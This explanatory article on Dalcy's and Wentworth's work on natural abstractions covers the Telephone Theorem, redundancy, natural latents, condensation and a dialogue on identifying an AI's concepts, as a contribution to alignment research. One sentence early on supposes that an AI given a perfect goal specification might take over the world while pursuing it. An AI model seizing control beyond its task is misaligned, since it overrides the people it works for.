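# Dalcy's LessWrong writing on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

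## The hypothesis and what Dalcy has written about it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is John Wentworth's conjecture about how minds come to divide the physical world into things and kinds of things. He proposes that a small amount of information is enough to summarise most physical systems, and that many kinds of mind will settle on the same summaries. Wentworth researches AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. He developed the idea in posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and in April 2021 announced a project to test it. Dalcy, a LessWrong contributor, has since restated and reworked parts of the idea in short notes, a few posts and a published dialogue.

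Wentworth's 2021 statement, which serves as the definition on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, contains three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well. According to Wentworth, the facts about most systems that help predict things far away, whether in space, in time or in some looser sense, are "low-dimensional", meaning that they take far fewer numbers to state than a full description of the system (the low-level system). A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer who wants to know how hard the air will push on a piston needs only its pressure, volume and temperature. Those three numbers are a summary, which is a function of the low-level system that keeps some information and discards the rest. Some of the discarded information would still improve predictions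 slightly, such as knowing about a draught inside the container. Low-dimensionality is therefore a matter of how soon extra numbers stop improving predictions by much, and Wentworth expects that to happen early.

The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people already use. Temperature is an easy case because physicists chose it for this purpose, but Wentworth also means concepts such as trees and chairs. In the 2021 wording, the summaries are "exactly" the objects and concepts typical of human thought. In a shorter description on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth writes only that most human concepts work this way, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Wentworth also argues there that something like the first claim has to be true fairly often, because otherwise science could not work as it does. An experimenter can ignore nearly everything outside the laboratory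 and still get a result that someone else can repeat.

The third claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, including human brains and artificial networks, will learn approximately the same concepts. Wentworth means this as a claim about the internal structure of minds, so two systems that made identical predictions and recommended identical actions would not count as convergent if their internal structures were quite different.

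The three claims can fail separately. For example, the world might abstract well, but people might use other concepts because of evolution or culture. "Justice" is a more likely example of such a concept than "tree", since it probably depends a good deal on human social instincts.

The obvious objections to the hypothesis concern convergence. People have nearly identical brains and still disagree about concepts. Some ancient cultures had no number zero. Traditional Pacific navigators tracked a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding their descriptions. Wentworth grants that minds pick different concepts. A tribe on an equatorial island will never need the concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface will have no use for the concept of a tree. But he denies that the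 options form a continuum. On this view, no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree", so a mind's values affect which concepts it picks but not which ones are available.

Wentworth's evidence is that one person can learn what another means by a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if there were as many candidate meanings as arrangements of molecules. This is a decent argument about communication between people, but a weaker one about machines, because two people share a brain design as well as a world, and either could be what narrows down the candidates. Wentworth also concedes in the reply that an AI could lack many of the concepts people care about, provided that the concepts it does have come from the same set that people draw on.

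Wentworth's interest in abstraction comes from alignment. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) proposes to first clear up enough of the confusion about agency and abstraction to make interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) work reliably, then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, and then point the AI's own search process at that target. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains the focus on concepts. People hold their values in terms of human concepts, so an AI pursuing those values needs its own working version of the same concepts, with its goals wired into them. A separate record of what humans mean by their words would not be enough. If the convergence claim is true, a capable AI will form many of the right concepts on its own, and people will then have to find them.

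Wentworth doesn't present this as a full solution. Given a perfect specification of "a strawberry on a plate", an AI would really put a strawberry on a plate, but it might also take over the world in the process.

### Entropy, shared information and Bayes nets

Both Wentworth and Dalcy write in the language of probability and information theory, and five ideas from it carry most of the load.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6 bits, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

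Mutual information is how much one quantity reveals about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If someone rolls a die and announces only whether the number is even, the announcement gives 1 bit of information about the roll and leaves about 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

A bag of two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, illustrates conditional independence. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. If the first flip is heads, the chance that the second is heads rises from 50% to 82%, so the flips carry information about each other (0.32 bits, by the formula above). But once an observer knows which coin was drawn, the first flip doesn't help predict the second, so the flips are independent given the coin.

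The identity of the coin is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. After twenty flips, an onlooker can usually tell which coin it is, even with any one flip hidden. Wentworth later made this redundancy a requirement for what he calls a natural latent.

A Bayes net is a drawing of such facts, with a node for each variable and arrows between some of them. The pattern of arrows encodes which variables are independent given which others. Here one arrow runs from the coin to each flip and none runs between the flips, so the joint probability factors as P(coin) × P(flip 1 | coin) × P(flip 2 | coin). A net with arrows from flip 1 to the coin and from the coin to flip 2 encodes the same independence, even though flip 1 does not cause the choice of coin. Probabilities alone therefore do not determine the direction of causation, and much of Dalcy's later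 writing starts from that problem.

### Dalcy's texts

Dalcy claims "a keen interest in agent foundations" on a public profile. The LessWrong *Agent Foundations* page describes the field as an attempt to resolve fundamental confusions about intelligent agents, meaning minds that try to bring about what they want. Natural abstraction is one of several related interests in Dalcy's writing, and the relevant texts are mostly short.

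Up to February 2025, Dalcy had published only brief restatements and extensions of parts of the hypothesis, not a full-length restatement. None turns up later in LessWrong's list of agent foundations posts, which runs to September 2026. The only entry there under Dalcy's name alone is a July 2023 post about preparing for long timelines. The list omits the names on jointly written posts, so a later collaboration is possible. Daniel C, Dalcy's partner in the dialogue, later wrote two posts about abstraction, one in December 2025 on its relation to the algorithmic Markov condition and one in March 2026 on natural latents and a related theory called condensation. Both are listed among Daniel C's own posts, and nothing connects them with Dalcy.

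Readers who remember a long distillation of Wentworth's programme are probably thinking of *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, which Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published on 16 March 2023. Dalcy was not an author. Jenner wrote most of the text and devised its breakdown into key claims. Lang wrote most of the mathematics and proved a generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which concerns when fixed-size summaries can capture everything relevant in a growing body of data. Chan wrote most of the section on related work and formally proved Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, which concerns the information that survives a long chain of transmission. The three also criticised the programme's progress to date, relevance to alignment and research methods.

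Dalcy's earliest relevant text, written before mid-March 2024, is a few lines about mutual information. Dalcy observes that several definitions of mutual information are equivalent for two variables but give different quantities for three or more. Co-information is the information that all the variables share. For three variables, it is I(X;Y) minus the information X and Y still share once Z is known. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Bound information is the joint entropy minus the entropy that remains in each variable once all the others are known. Two small examples with fair coins show how much the three quantities can differ.

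| Three variables | Co-information | Total correlation | Bound information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip, copied three times | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two separate flips, and a record of whether they match | −1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Dalcy complains that total correlation seems to overcount, and the first row confirms this by counting a single bit as two. Dalcy also finds co-information too sensitive, because one independent pair makes it zero. In fact, it can even be negative, as the second row shows. Dalcy is more positive about bound information as a tool for studying time series.

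The note makes no link to natural abstraction, but the relevance is fairly direct. Wentworth came to describe abstractions as redundant information, which an observer can recover from any of many different parts of a system. In the first row, an observer can recover the bit from any one copy. In the second row, no single variable gives any information about any other, yet bound information is at its highest. The choice of how to measure sharing therefore matters for a theory built on redundancy.

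Dalcy explicitly connected Wentworth's hypothesis to computational mechanics in a later note, from around 2024, on reasons for being interested in that field. Researchers in computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield helped found, look for the smallest model that predicts a random process as well as possible. They build this model, called an epsilon machine, by grouping together all the past histories that lead to the same forecast. For a sequence of coin flips in which two tails never occur in a row, the model needs only two states, because the only useful information is whether the last flip was tails. Both approaches discard information that doesn't help with prediction, but Wentworth keeps only what still matters at a distance, while an epsilon machine keeps everything that helps predict the future of the process, including its very next step.

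Dalcy was interested in a result by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the output of a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process assigns probabilities to the hidden states and updates them with each new symbol. When plotted as points, these successive beliefs can form a fractal, and Shai and Riechers found the same fractal in the network's internal activations. Dalcy proposes working in the opposite direction, by first finding a fractal in a network's activations and then working out which process in the environment it corresponds to. Dalcy describes matching structures in the environment to the concepts a mind uses as a major part of the natural abstractions programme, so such a method would be a concrete tool for it. Dalcy presents the idea as something that "would be cool" and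 reports no experiment.

In the same note, Dalcy discussed a more ambitious idea from Crutchfield's paper *The Calculi of Emergence*, which raised the possibility of building epsilon machines on top of epsilon machines. A raw stream of data would become a tree, then a Markov model, then a more powerful kind of automaton, each more compact than the last. Dalcy thought this sounded like "natural abstractions in its wildest dreams", a procedure that takes any data stream and automatically returns its layers of abstraction. But almost nobody seemed to have developed the idea since, and Dalcy had the impression that academics in the field had put far more effort into theory than into reconstructing these machines from noisy, real-world data, which is the work a test of Wentworth's hypothesis would most need.

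Other texts from around 2024 are about causality. In one short note, Dalcy proposes a causal test of whether a system can be abstracted, and posts from August 2024 deal with Bayes nets and causal variables. Dalcy also wrote about selection theorems, which establish what properties a system must have if some process selected it for performing well, and asked what sort of proof could establish a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Wentworth's convergence claim depends on the answer, since two minds that behave alike may still hold different concepts.

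Dalcy engages with the hypothesis most directly in Daniel C's *Towards building blocks of ontologies* (8 February 2025), a dialogue about how to locate concepts inside an AI's model of the world. Daniel C was working on this problem during an agent foundations fellowship with Alex Altair, and used the conversations to find out where people stopped following an explanation. Another participant, Alfred Harwood, had published *Abstractions are not Natural* three months earlier. Dalcy's contribution begins "Rephrasing in my terms" and restates a concept's meaning as a summary of its relations to everything else in the model.

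## Wentworth's case for abstraction as information that survives distance

Wentworth has spent several years trying to formalize the claim that the world abstracts well. He began with how information fades over distance, moved on to information that many parts of a system share, and since about 2023 has worked mainly with natural latents. The theorems have become cleaner, but they are still some way from proving the hypothesis.

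### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compares physical influence to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and usually garble it by the end. Physics is local, so a toaster can affect a distant thermometer only through the layers of air between them. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of a Bayes net from the rest. Once an observer knows the full state of the layer, nothing else on the toaster's side helps predict the thermometer's side.

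Suppose the message is one fair bit, and each layer copies it from the layer before with a 10% chance of flipping it. The correlation with the original is 0.8ⁿ after n steps. The first copy carries 0.53 bits of information about the original and the fifth about 0.08. After 20 steps the correlation is about 0.012, and someone guessing the original from the last copy will be right 50.6% of the time. A second bit that every layer copies without error would arrive intact however long the chain is.

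In Wentworth's general argument, each layer of the chain depends only on the one before it, so the mutual information between the start of the chain and the current layer can never rise. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and far enough along the chain each step loses almost no information. He then shows that two neighbouring layers can hold exactly the same information about the start only if some quantity is always equal in both and carries all of that information. He calls this a deterministic constraint.

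Wentworth's main physical example is a box of gas, where the layers are snapshots of the molecules at successive times. Chaotic collisions soon scramble almost every detail, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists describe a gas using these quantities or equivalent ones, and Wentworth thinks most human abstractions arise in a similar way.

Information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the limit, so a constraint doesn't have to be exact at any earlier step. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, throwing the original away, cutting two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error in every cut. No string exactly matches its parent. But the errors average out over more and more strings, so the average length barely changes between later generations. In the limit, the strings carry as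 much information about the original as one measurement with the error of a single cut.

In the 2023 distillation, Chan formally proves that every layer has a summary containing everything the layer reveals about the starting state, and that these summaries converge along the chain. The summary is the probability of each possible starting state, given the layer. One reader commented on Wentworth's post that this seemed close to a tautology, since an observer's best prediction contains everything the observer needs for that prediction.

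However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the summary is small. A file that passes through a hundred mail servers arrives with every bit intact, which satisfies the theorem without abstracting anything. Jenner, Lang and Chan complained that Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. They also objected to the infinite limit. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before it could affect another galaxy. Most everyday concepts are likewise useful only over some range of distances.

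### Redundancy and resampling

The Telephone Theorem also gives a different summary for each choice of chain. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth looks for a single summary that works for all of them. He starts by observing that people can learn about a good abstraction from many places. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear, even a patch of about a hundred atoms, gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning.

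To make this precise, he uses a procedure called resampling:

1. Start with a set of variables, their joint probability distribution and a value for each.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given all the others.
3. Repeat many times, and see what information about the original values remains.

If someone discards and replaces the data for one patch of the gear, the new patch will turn at the same speed, because the other patches still determine it, but its individual atoms will jiggle differently. After many such replacements, the speed is preserved but the original jiggling is lost.

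Wentworth's simplest example has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable from the other gives the same value, so the information lasts forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about the original flip is left. This works like the noisy chain in the Telephone Theorem, except that the information passes back and forth between two variables instead of down a line.

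That similarity is the core of the argument that both approaches find the same abstraction. If a quantity survives a long chain, an observer can compute it from any single later layer. Redrawing one variable disturbs at most one layer, so the other layers still hold the quantity and resampling preserves it. Anything that survives distance along any chain should therefore also survive resampling. Given everything that survives resampling, distant parts of the system should be independent.

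This argument is plausible but much less secure than the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth says he was aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expected subtle errors in the proofs. Jenner, Lang and Chan sketched a similar argument but did not manage to formalise it. Wentworth had also claimed that once an observer knows the surviving information, the remaining details still interact only with their neighbours. By early 2023 he had told Jenner, Lang and Chan that his proof of this was incorrect.

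The definition has a more basic problem with finite systems. If every combination of values has some chance of occurring, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting point. Statisticians use essentially the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw random samples, and they rely on this loss of information. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that an ordinary finite system with any noise in it has no abstractions.

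Wentworth answers that large systems lose information very slowly. Suppose someone measures a stick 10,000 times with a typical error of 1 cm, then alternates between redrawing the length from the measurements and redrawing the measurements from the length. Each redraw shifts the estimate by about 0.01 cm, so the length drifts by about 0.1 cm after 100 redraws and about 10 cm after a million. With infinitely many measurements, it would never drift. The result therefore depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws goes to infinity first, and Wentworth says he handles such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them". To apply the result to real systems, he needs a rule for how slow is slow enough, which the 2022 post doesn't supply.

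Redundancy can also be trivial. If a system contains an exact duplicate of every variable, all of its information survives resampling one variable at a time, including details nobody would call an abstraction. The obvious fix is to resample several variables at once, but then someone has to decide how many.

Whether information is redundant also depends on the choice of variables. Jenner, Lang and Chan describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The position of either one reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. Describing the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them removes the redundancy, because only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that it makes little sense to mix the states of distant patches of space.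 Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass of a large group of particles does mix distant states and is a reasonable variable to use. The critics seem to have the better example, though locality may still rule out most of the strange descriptions.

Wentworth ended the 2022 post by calling the first part of the hypothesis, that far-away information has a low-dimensional summary, "basically proven" if the proofs held up. Jenner, Lang and Chan pointed out that the theorems did not show that the summary is low-dimensional. Wentworth largely agreed, replying that he had been overexcited and that his intuitions about physics had led him to assume there would be few deterministic constraints, which is arguably false in general. He also agreed that the theory needed to handle finite systems, and later added that this had been harder than he expected.

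### Natural latents

Natural latents avoid infinite limits altogether. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
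- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In practice redundancy is only approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by H(Λ | Xᵢ), the entropy that remains in Λ after an observer has seen one part. For systems with many parts, some versions of the theory require only that an observer can recover Λ from all but one of the parts.

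In the earlier example of a bag with two biased coins, the identity of the drawn coin is a nearly perfect natural latent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of twenty. Given which coin was drawn, the batches are independent. Either batch alone also identifies the coin almost with certainty, leaving about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty on average.

The main theorem concerns translation between latents. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can read it off either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information the two parts share. Anything they share must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent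 must then be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent can contain much more information than Alice's. But if both are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents' concepts contain the same information.

The theorem also tolerates small errors in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The redundant quantity is the median of one batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The other batch usually has the same median unless the coin is close to fair, so knowing that batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of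 uncertainty about the median.

The bias is a slightly imperfect natural latent because its exact value can't be recovered from one batch: 1,000 flips determine it only to within about three percentage points. Rounding the bias improves redundancy, but if the rounding is too coarse, the batches are no longer independent given the rounded value. Larger batches reduce this tradeoff.

The proofs are complete, so the doubts are about their assumptions. One assumption is that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, which brings back the problem of choosing variables. Another is that a natural latent exists, and often it doesn't. An exact one exists only when the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the temperature of a gas comes close, because it can be estimated from any sizeable chunk and distant chunks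 are otherwise unrelated, but they offer this as intuition, not proof.

The agents must also make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by Wentworth and Lorell, had already shown that nearly the same predictions may not be enough. Suppose Alice thinks two very long bit strings are unrelated, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one is a noisy copy of the other. They will assign almost the same probability to any outcome. Alice has an exact natural latent, although it contains no information. If the strings are long enough, Bob doesn't have even an approximate one, because noisy copies share a lot of information but hardly any of it can be determined with certainty from either copy. This is a serious limitation because real agents never agree perfectly.

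### From shared information to shared concepts

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish Wentworth's convergence claim, which is about the internal structure of minds. "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that some function exists. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message easily but is practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can use it. Two minds could likewise hold identical information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth accepted this criticism completely in 2023 and said that representation had been his main topic for the previous month. In 2025 he and Lorell still promised only translation "in principle".

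The claim that minds use natural latents is also a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons they might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited internal bandwidth should tend to pass it along. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. As evidence that convergence happens in practice, they mention that engineers can merge separately trained neural networks or graft parts of one onto another. Jenner, Lang and Chan had listed evidence on both sides, including networks with the same architecture that saw the same data in the same order and still learned different representations. These findings bear on convergence in general but don't test whether the shared structure consists of natural latents.

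There have been few direct tests. Wentworth reported in 2022 that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, had basically failed, while a "local" version had worked quite well in an image-generating network. He had not written up either experiment when the 2023 criticisms appeared, and said his priority was to find the right answers quickly rather than to build a defensible case.

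In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, from December 2025, Wentworth calls natural latents "a major foothold" and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but says his main focus has shifted to finding the next. The existing theory indicates which information matters at a distance, but gives little guidance on how to represent that information or on the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the gas law relating pressure to temperature. It also provides no way to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by wires.

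He now separates work that starts from physical systems, where he has made most of his progress, from work that starts by looking inside trained networks, which he describes as much more wide open. Some readers thought even this was too optimistic. One compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, because many separate ideas go into either. Another argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the design of the human mind, and so might not be natural for an AI even if temperature is.

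### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, published in 2025, is a theory of concepts with a similar aim. In *Elementary condensation* (2026), Kirchner sees a strong family resemblance between it and Wentworth's hypothesis. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible in total.

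Because visitors ask several questions at once, it is better to write shared material down only once. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so differential equations should get their own notebook, tagged for both subjects. In the probabilistic version, notebooks become latent variables and length becomes entropy. For flips of one biased coin, the notebook that clerks always fetch holds the bias, and each flip has a small notebook for whatever the bias doesn't determine.

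A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same data approximately correspond. This resembles the agreement between two natural latents, and a March 2026 post by Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C makes the relation exact. Putting a natural latent in a notebook that the clerk always fetches, and everything else in single-question notebooks, gives a condensation. Conversely, pooling all the notebooks with more than one tag gives a natural latent of the weaker kind, recoverable from all the parts but one.

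Condensation is therefore the more general theory. A natural latent is a single piece of shared information, while a condensation divides that information according to which parts share it. Eisenstat's example in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two dice. One sum gives little information about any particular die, but many sums reveal all the biases, and each bias gets its own latent. Eisenstat admits that the example is artificial and would like better ones.

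Some data can't be condensed well. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a record of whether they match, any two variables are independent, so no two of them can usefully share a notebook. But three separate notebooks would hold three bits, and the variables contain only two bits in total. Demski also warns that the theory, like natural latents, doesn't account for the amount of computation required. A clerk who needs a thousand years to work out the answer from a short notebook gets the same score as one who can read it off the page.

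## Dalcy's restatement of concepts as summaries of relations

Wentworth's theorems assume a world already divided into variables. The February 2025 dialogue *Towards building blocks of ontologies* instead starts from an AI's model of the world and asks what an outsider would need to interpret one piece of it. Daniel C calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world.

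An observer who sees only that a neuron's activation is 0.7 can't tell what it means without knowing how the network computed it and what later neurons do with it. Daniel C argues that these relations are part of the neuron's meaning. But a full description of the network would include unnecessary detail, such as the differences between inputs that produce the same 0.7. The goal is a unit with just enough relational information to be interpreted in isolation. A neuron's parameters don't qualify, because a neuron with the same parameters could be anywhere in the network.

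Words such as "behind" make this harder. People can understand that one object is behind another even if they have never seen either before. A Bayes net defines each variable by its links to the variables already in the net, so the definition doesn't specify how that variable would relate to new ones. "Behind" also has to be the same concept whether it relates a cat to a sofa or the Moon to a cloud.

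Daniel C also treats natural latents as redundant information. Inside a world model, the variables that share this information may hold it in different formats, so a natural latent would have to adapt to each format. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem concerns only whether one latent determines another, so it doesn't address these differences in format.

### Dalcy's turn in the dialogue

Dalcy contributes a single turn and begins by proposing that a node's meaning comes from a low-dimensional summary of its "relational information" with the rest of the network. Dalcy then suggests, with a question mark, that Bayes nets and structural causal models don't treat this information as fundamental and can only derive it.

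A causal model of a heated room might have variables for the temperature, the thermostat's reading and the heater. One equation sets the reading to the temperature plus a small error, and another turns the heater on when the reading falls below 20°C. A person can see what role the reading plays, but no variable in the model represents that role. To create such a variable, Dalcy suggests applying a function called SummaryOf to the reading's incoming and outgoing equations and the variables they connect it to. Dalcy calls this "kind of awkward" and doesn't say how the function would work.

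This is more awkward when relations repeat. A model of fifty such rooms has fifty copies of each equation, and no variable represents the fact that the copies are the same. Dalcy's own example is a dynamical Bayes net, which reuses one pattern of relations at every time step.

Dalcy wants a formalism that represents relational information as an explicit variable that other parts of the model can access directly. The formalism should also model relations between relations, so that concepts can form a hierarchy. In the heating example, one variable would hold the thermostat rule for all fifty rooms, and a higher-level variable might hold what thermostats have in common with pressure valves.

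Statisticians can already do some of this. If they don't know the 20°C setting, they can add it to the net as a variable with an arrow to every heater, and what they learn in one room will carry over to the others. But they still have to fix the form of the rule in advance. Wentworth had noted a similar gap in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, where he wrote that raw causal networks don't capture symmetry, such as the laws of physics staying the same over time. He usually pictures the world as causal submodels organised like programs, which can reuse one piece of code many times.

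Dalcy ends the turn by quoting Daniel C's claim that a concept should include some information about how it interacts with other variables but leave out the details that don't belong to it. Dalcy comments, "This part sounds important, but I don't get it."

Daniel C agreed with the rest of the restatement and added that explicit relational variables would let a concept move between contexts and still make sense. On the part Dalcy didn't follow, Daniel C explained that the representation of "behind" should include how the word interacts with any two objects, but not which objects they are in a given case. This clarifies the aim but doesn't give a general rule for what to leave out. "Behind" is an easy case because the speaker names the objects separately. With "chair", being in the kitchen is clearly incidental, but being the right height for a table might not be.

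### Harwood's questions to Daniel C

Alfred Harwood's questions are about ideas that Daniel C introduced after Dalcy's turn, so they are not objections to Dalcy's restatement.

The first of these ideas is that useful concepts should persist when theories change. Daniel C illustrates it with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours the shortest programs that reproduce the observations so far. The best program changes as new observations arrive. People can learn a lot of particle physics without changing their concept of a strawberry, so Daniel C looks for concepts in the information that many likely programs share.

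Harwood was not sure that concepts survive in this way. Someone who has studied modern physics still moves a chair using the intuition that things move when pushed. But Harwood thought this person's ontology had changed completely, and that the old one remained only as an approximation that takes little effort to use.

Daniel C accepted that the ontologies of Newtonian and quantum mechanics seem completely different, but pointed out that the theories share a lot of information. A physicist can get from classical to quantum mechanics by replacing certain functions with operators, which is much simpler than specifying quantum mechanics from scratch. Daniel C prefers to focus on what the theories share, because anyone trying to identify an AI's concepts has only current theories to work with and needs the result to remain valid under later ones.

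That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't fully answer Harwood, because scientists who change theories can keep information even when they abandon a concept. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they dropped phlogiston, they kept their observations about candles going out in closed jars.

Daniel C then proposed a way to build units that someone could interpret in isolation, a property the dialogue calls relational completeness. The meaning of such a unit is the set of sensory histories that would produce it. Raw sensory inputs have this property by assumption, and anything computed from relationally complete objects also has it if the function is stored with the result. Suppose a sensor has three pixels and a function counts how many are lit. The number 2 alone could mean anything, but "number of lit pixels: 2" picks out exactly three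 images, 110, 101 and 011. Another function can take that pair as input, and so on, with each function describing only its immediate inputs.

Harwood was inclined to accept the proof but questioned its starting point, asking how sensory input can be interpretable in isolation when two people who hear the same recording will give it different meanings if only one knows the language. Daniel C replied that sensory inputs are basic because the world model derives everything else from them. In this sense, the meaning of an observation is the set of environments that could have produced it, which is the same for every listener. Making sure that human observers interpret it correctly is "an additional task". The reply is consistent, but it leaves a large part of the original problem unsolved, because a researcher studying an AI's concepts is in much the same position as the listener who doesn't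 know the language.

Daniel C later added to each unit a rule for which other computations have to run first and a description of how later computations use the result. Dalcy's summary had already covered both incoming and outgoing relations, and the finished design comes close to the explicit relational variables Dalcy asked for. But the units are not entirely self-contained, because a reader still needs to know the full collection of functions under consideration. The dialogue doesn't test the design on a real network. The post had no comments by February 2026, so the only published responses to Dalcy's restatement are in the dialogue.

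### Two meanings of "summary"

Dalcy and Wentworth use "summary" for different things. Wentworth's summaries keep the information about a system that matters far away, which for the heated room might be the air temperature. Dalcy's summary of the temperature node would describe what affects the temperature and what the temperature affects. If the room warms from 19°C to 22°C, Wentworth's summary changes, but Dalcy's would stay the same.

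Wentworth and Dalcy also differ about what to discard. Wentworth drops information that matters only nearby, whereas Dalcy's example begins with a node's immediate neighbours. Wentworth expects small summaries because noise destroys most information as it travels. Dalcy gives no comparable reason to expect a node's role to compress well, and sometimes it won't, since a neuron, for example, can feed thousands of others with a different weight for each.

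The two kinds of summary can coincide when the same relation occurs many times. A coin's bias is a fact about the mechanism that produces flips, but it is also close to a natural latent over large batches of flips. Someone could likewise infer the thermostat rule from any large group of rooms. Once the rule is known, one group gives no further information about another if the rooms are otherwise unrelated, so the rule roughly meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent. "Behind" may work similarly, since people learn it from many different scenes. A role that only one node plays lacks this redundancy. Dalcy's account can still give that node a meaning, but Wentworth's main reason for expecting other minds to find the same concept no longer applies.

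### Matching the environment to the mind

The dialogue places a concept's meaning within a model, whereas Dalcy's earlier note on computational mechanics is about matching structures in the environment to concepts in the mind. The note is closer to Wentworth's description, because a model could give every node a neat internal role and still be wrong about the world.

Computational mechanics is useful here because the environment determines the model. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove optimality and uniqueness results for epsilon machines in *Computational Mechanics*. Relationally complete units, like the states of an epsilon machine, stand for groups of histories, but any function in the world model can define the groups for these units. Requiring the best forecast gives different minds a reason to form the same groups, at least if they see the same data and have a strong incentive to save memory.

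Dalcy proposes working backwards from a fractal in a network's activations to identify a process. This is harder than the original research because the shape alone may not identify the process. Shai and Riechers discuss the original research in Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). In the simplest case, a coin with a known bias has only one hidden state, so an ideal observer's beliefs about that state form a single point whether the coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. Researchers would also need to know how the beliefs change with each symbol and what the network predicts next.

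The hierarchical version that Dalcy hopes for would apply the same grouping procedure repeatedly. Imagine a source that emits a random number of a's, then exactly as many b's, and then starts again:

1. The raw data is a long string of letters.
2. A tree records which letters follow each short sequence, and how often.
3. Merging the branches that have the same future gives a Markov model, with states such as "three a's so far" and "two b's to go". A run can be any length, so the model needs infinitely many states.
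4. The states themselves follow a pattern, with each a adding one to the count and each b removing one. A machine with a stack, a pile of marks that it can add to or take from, needs only a few rules to do the same job.

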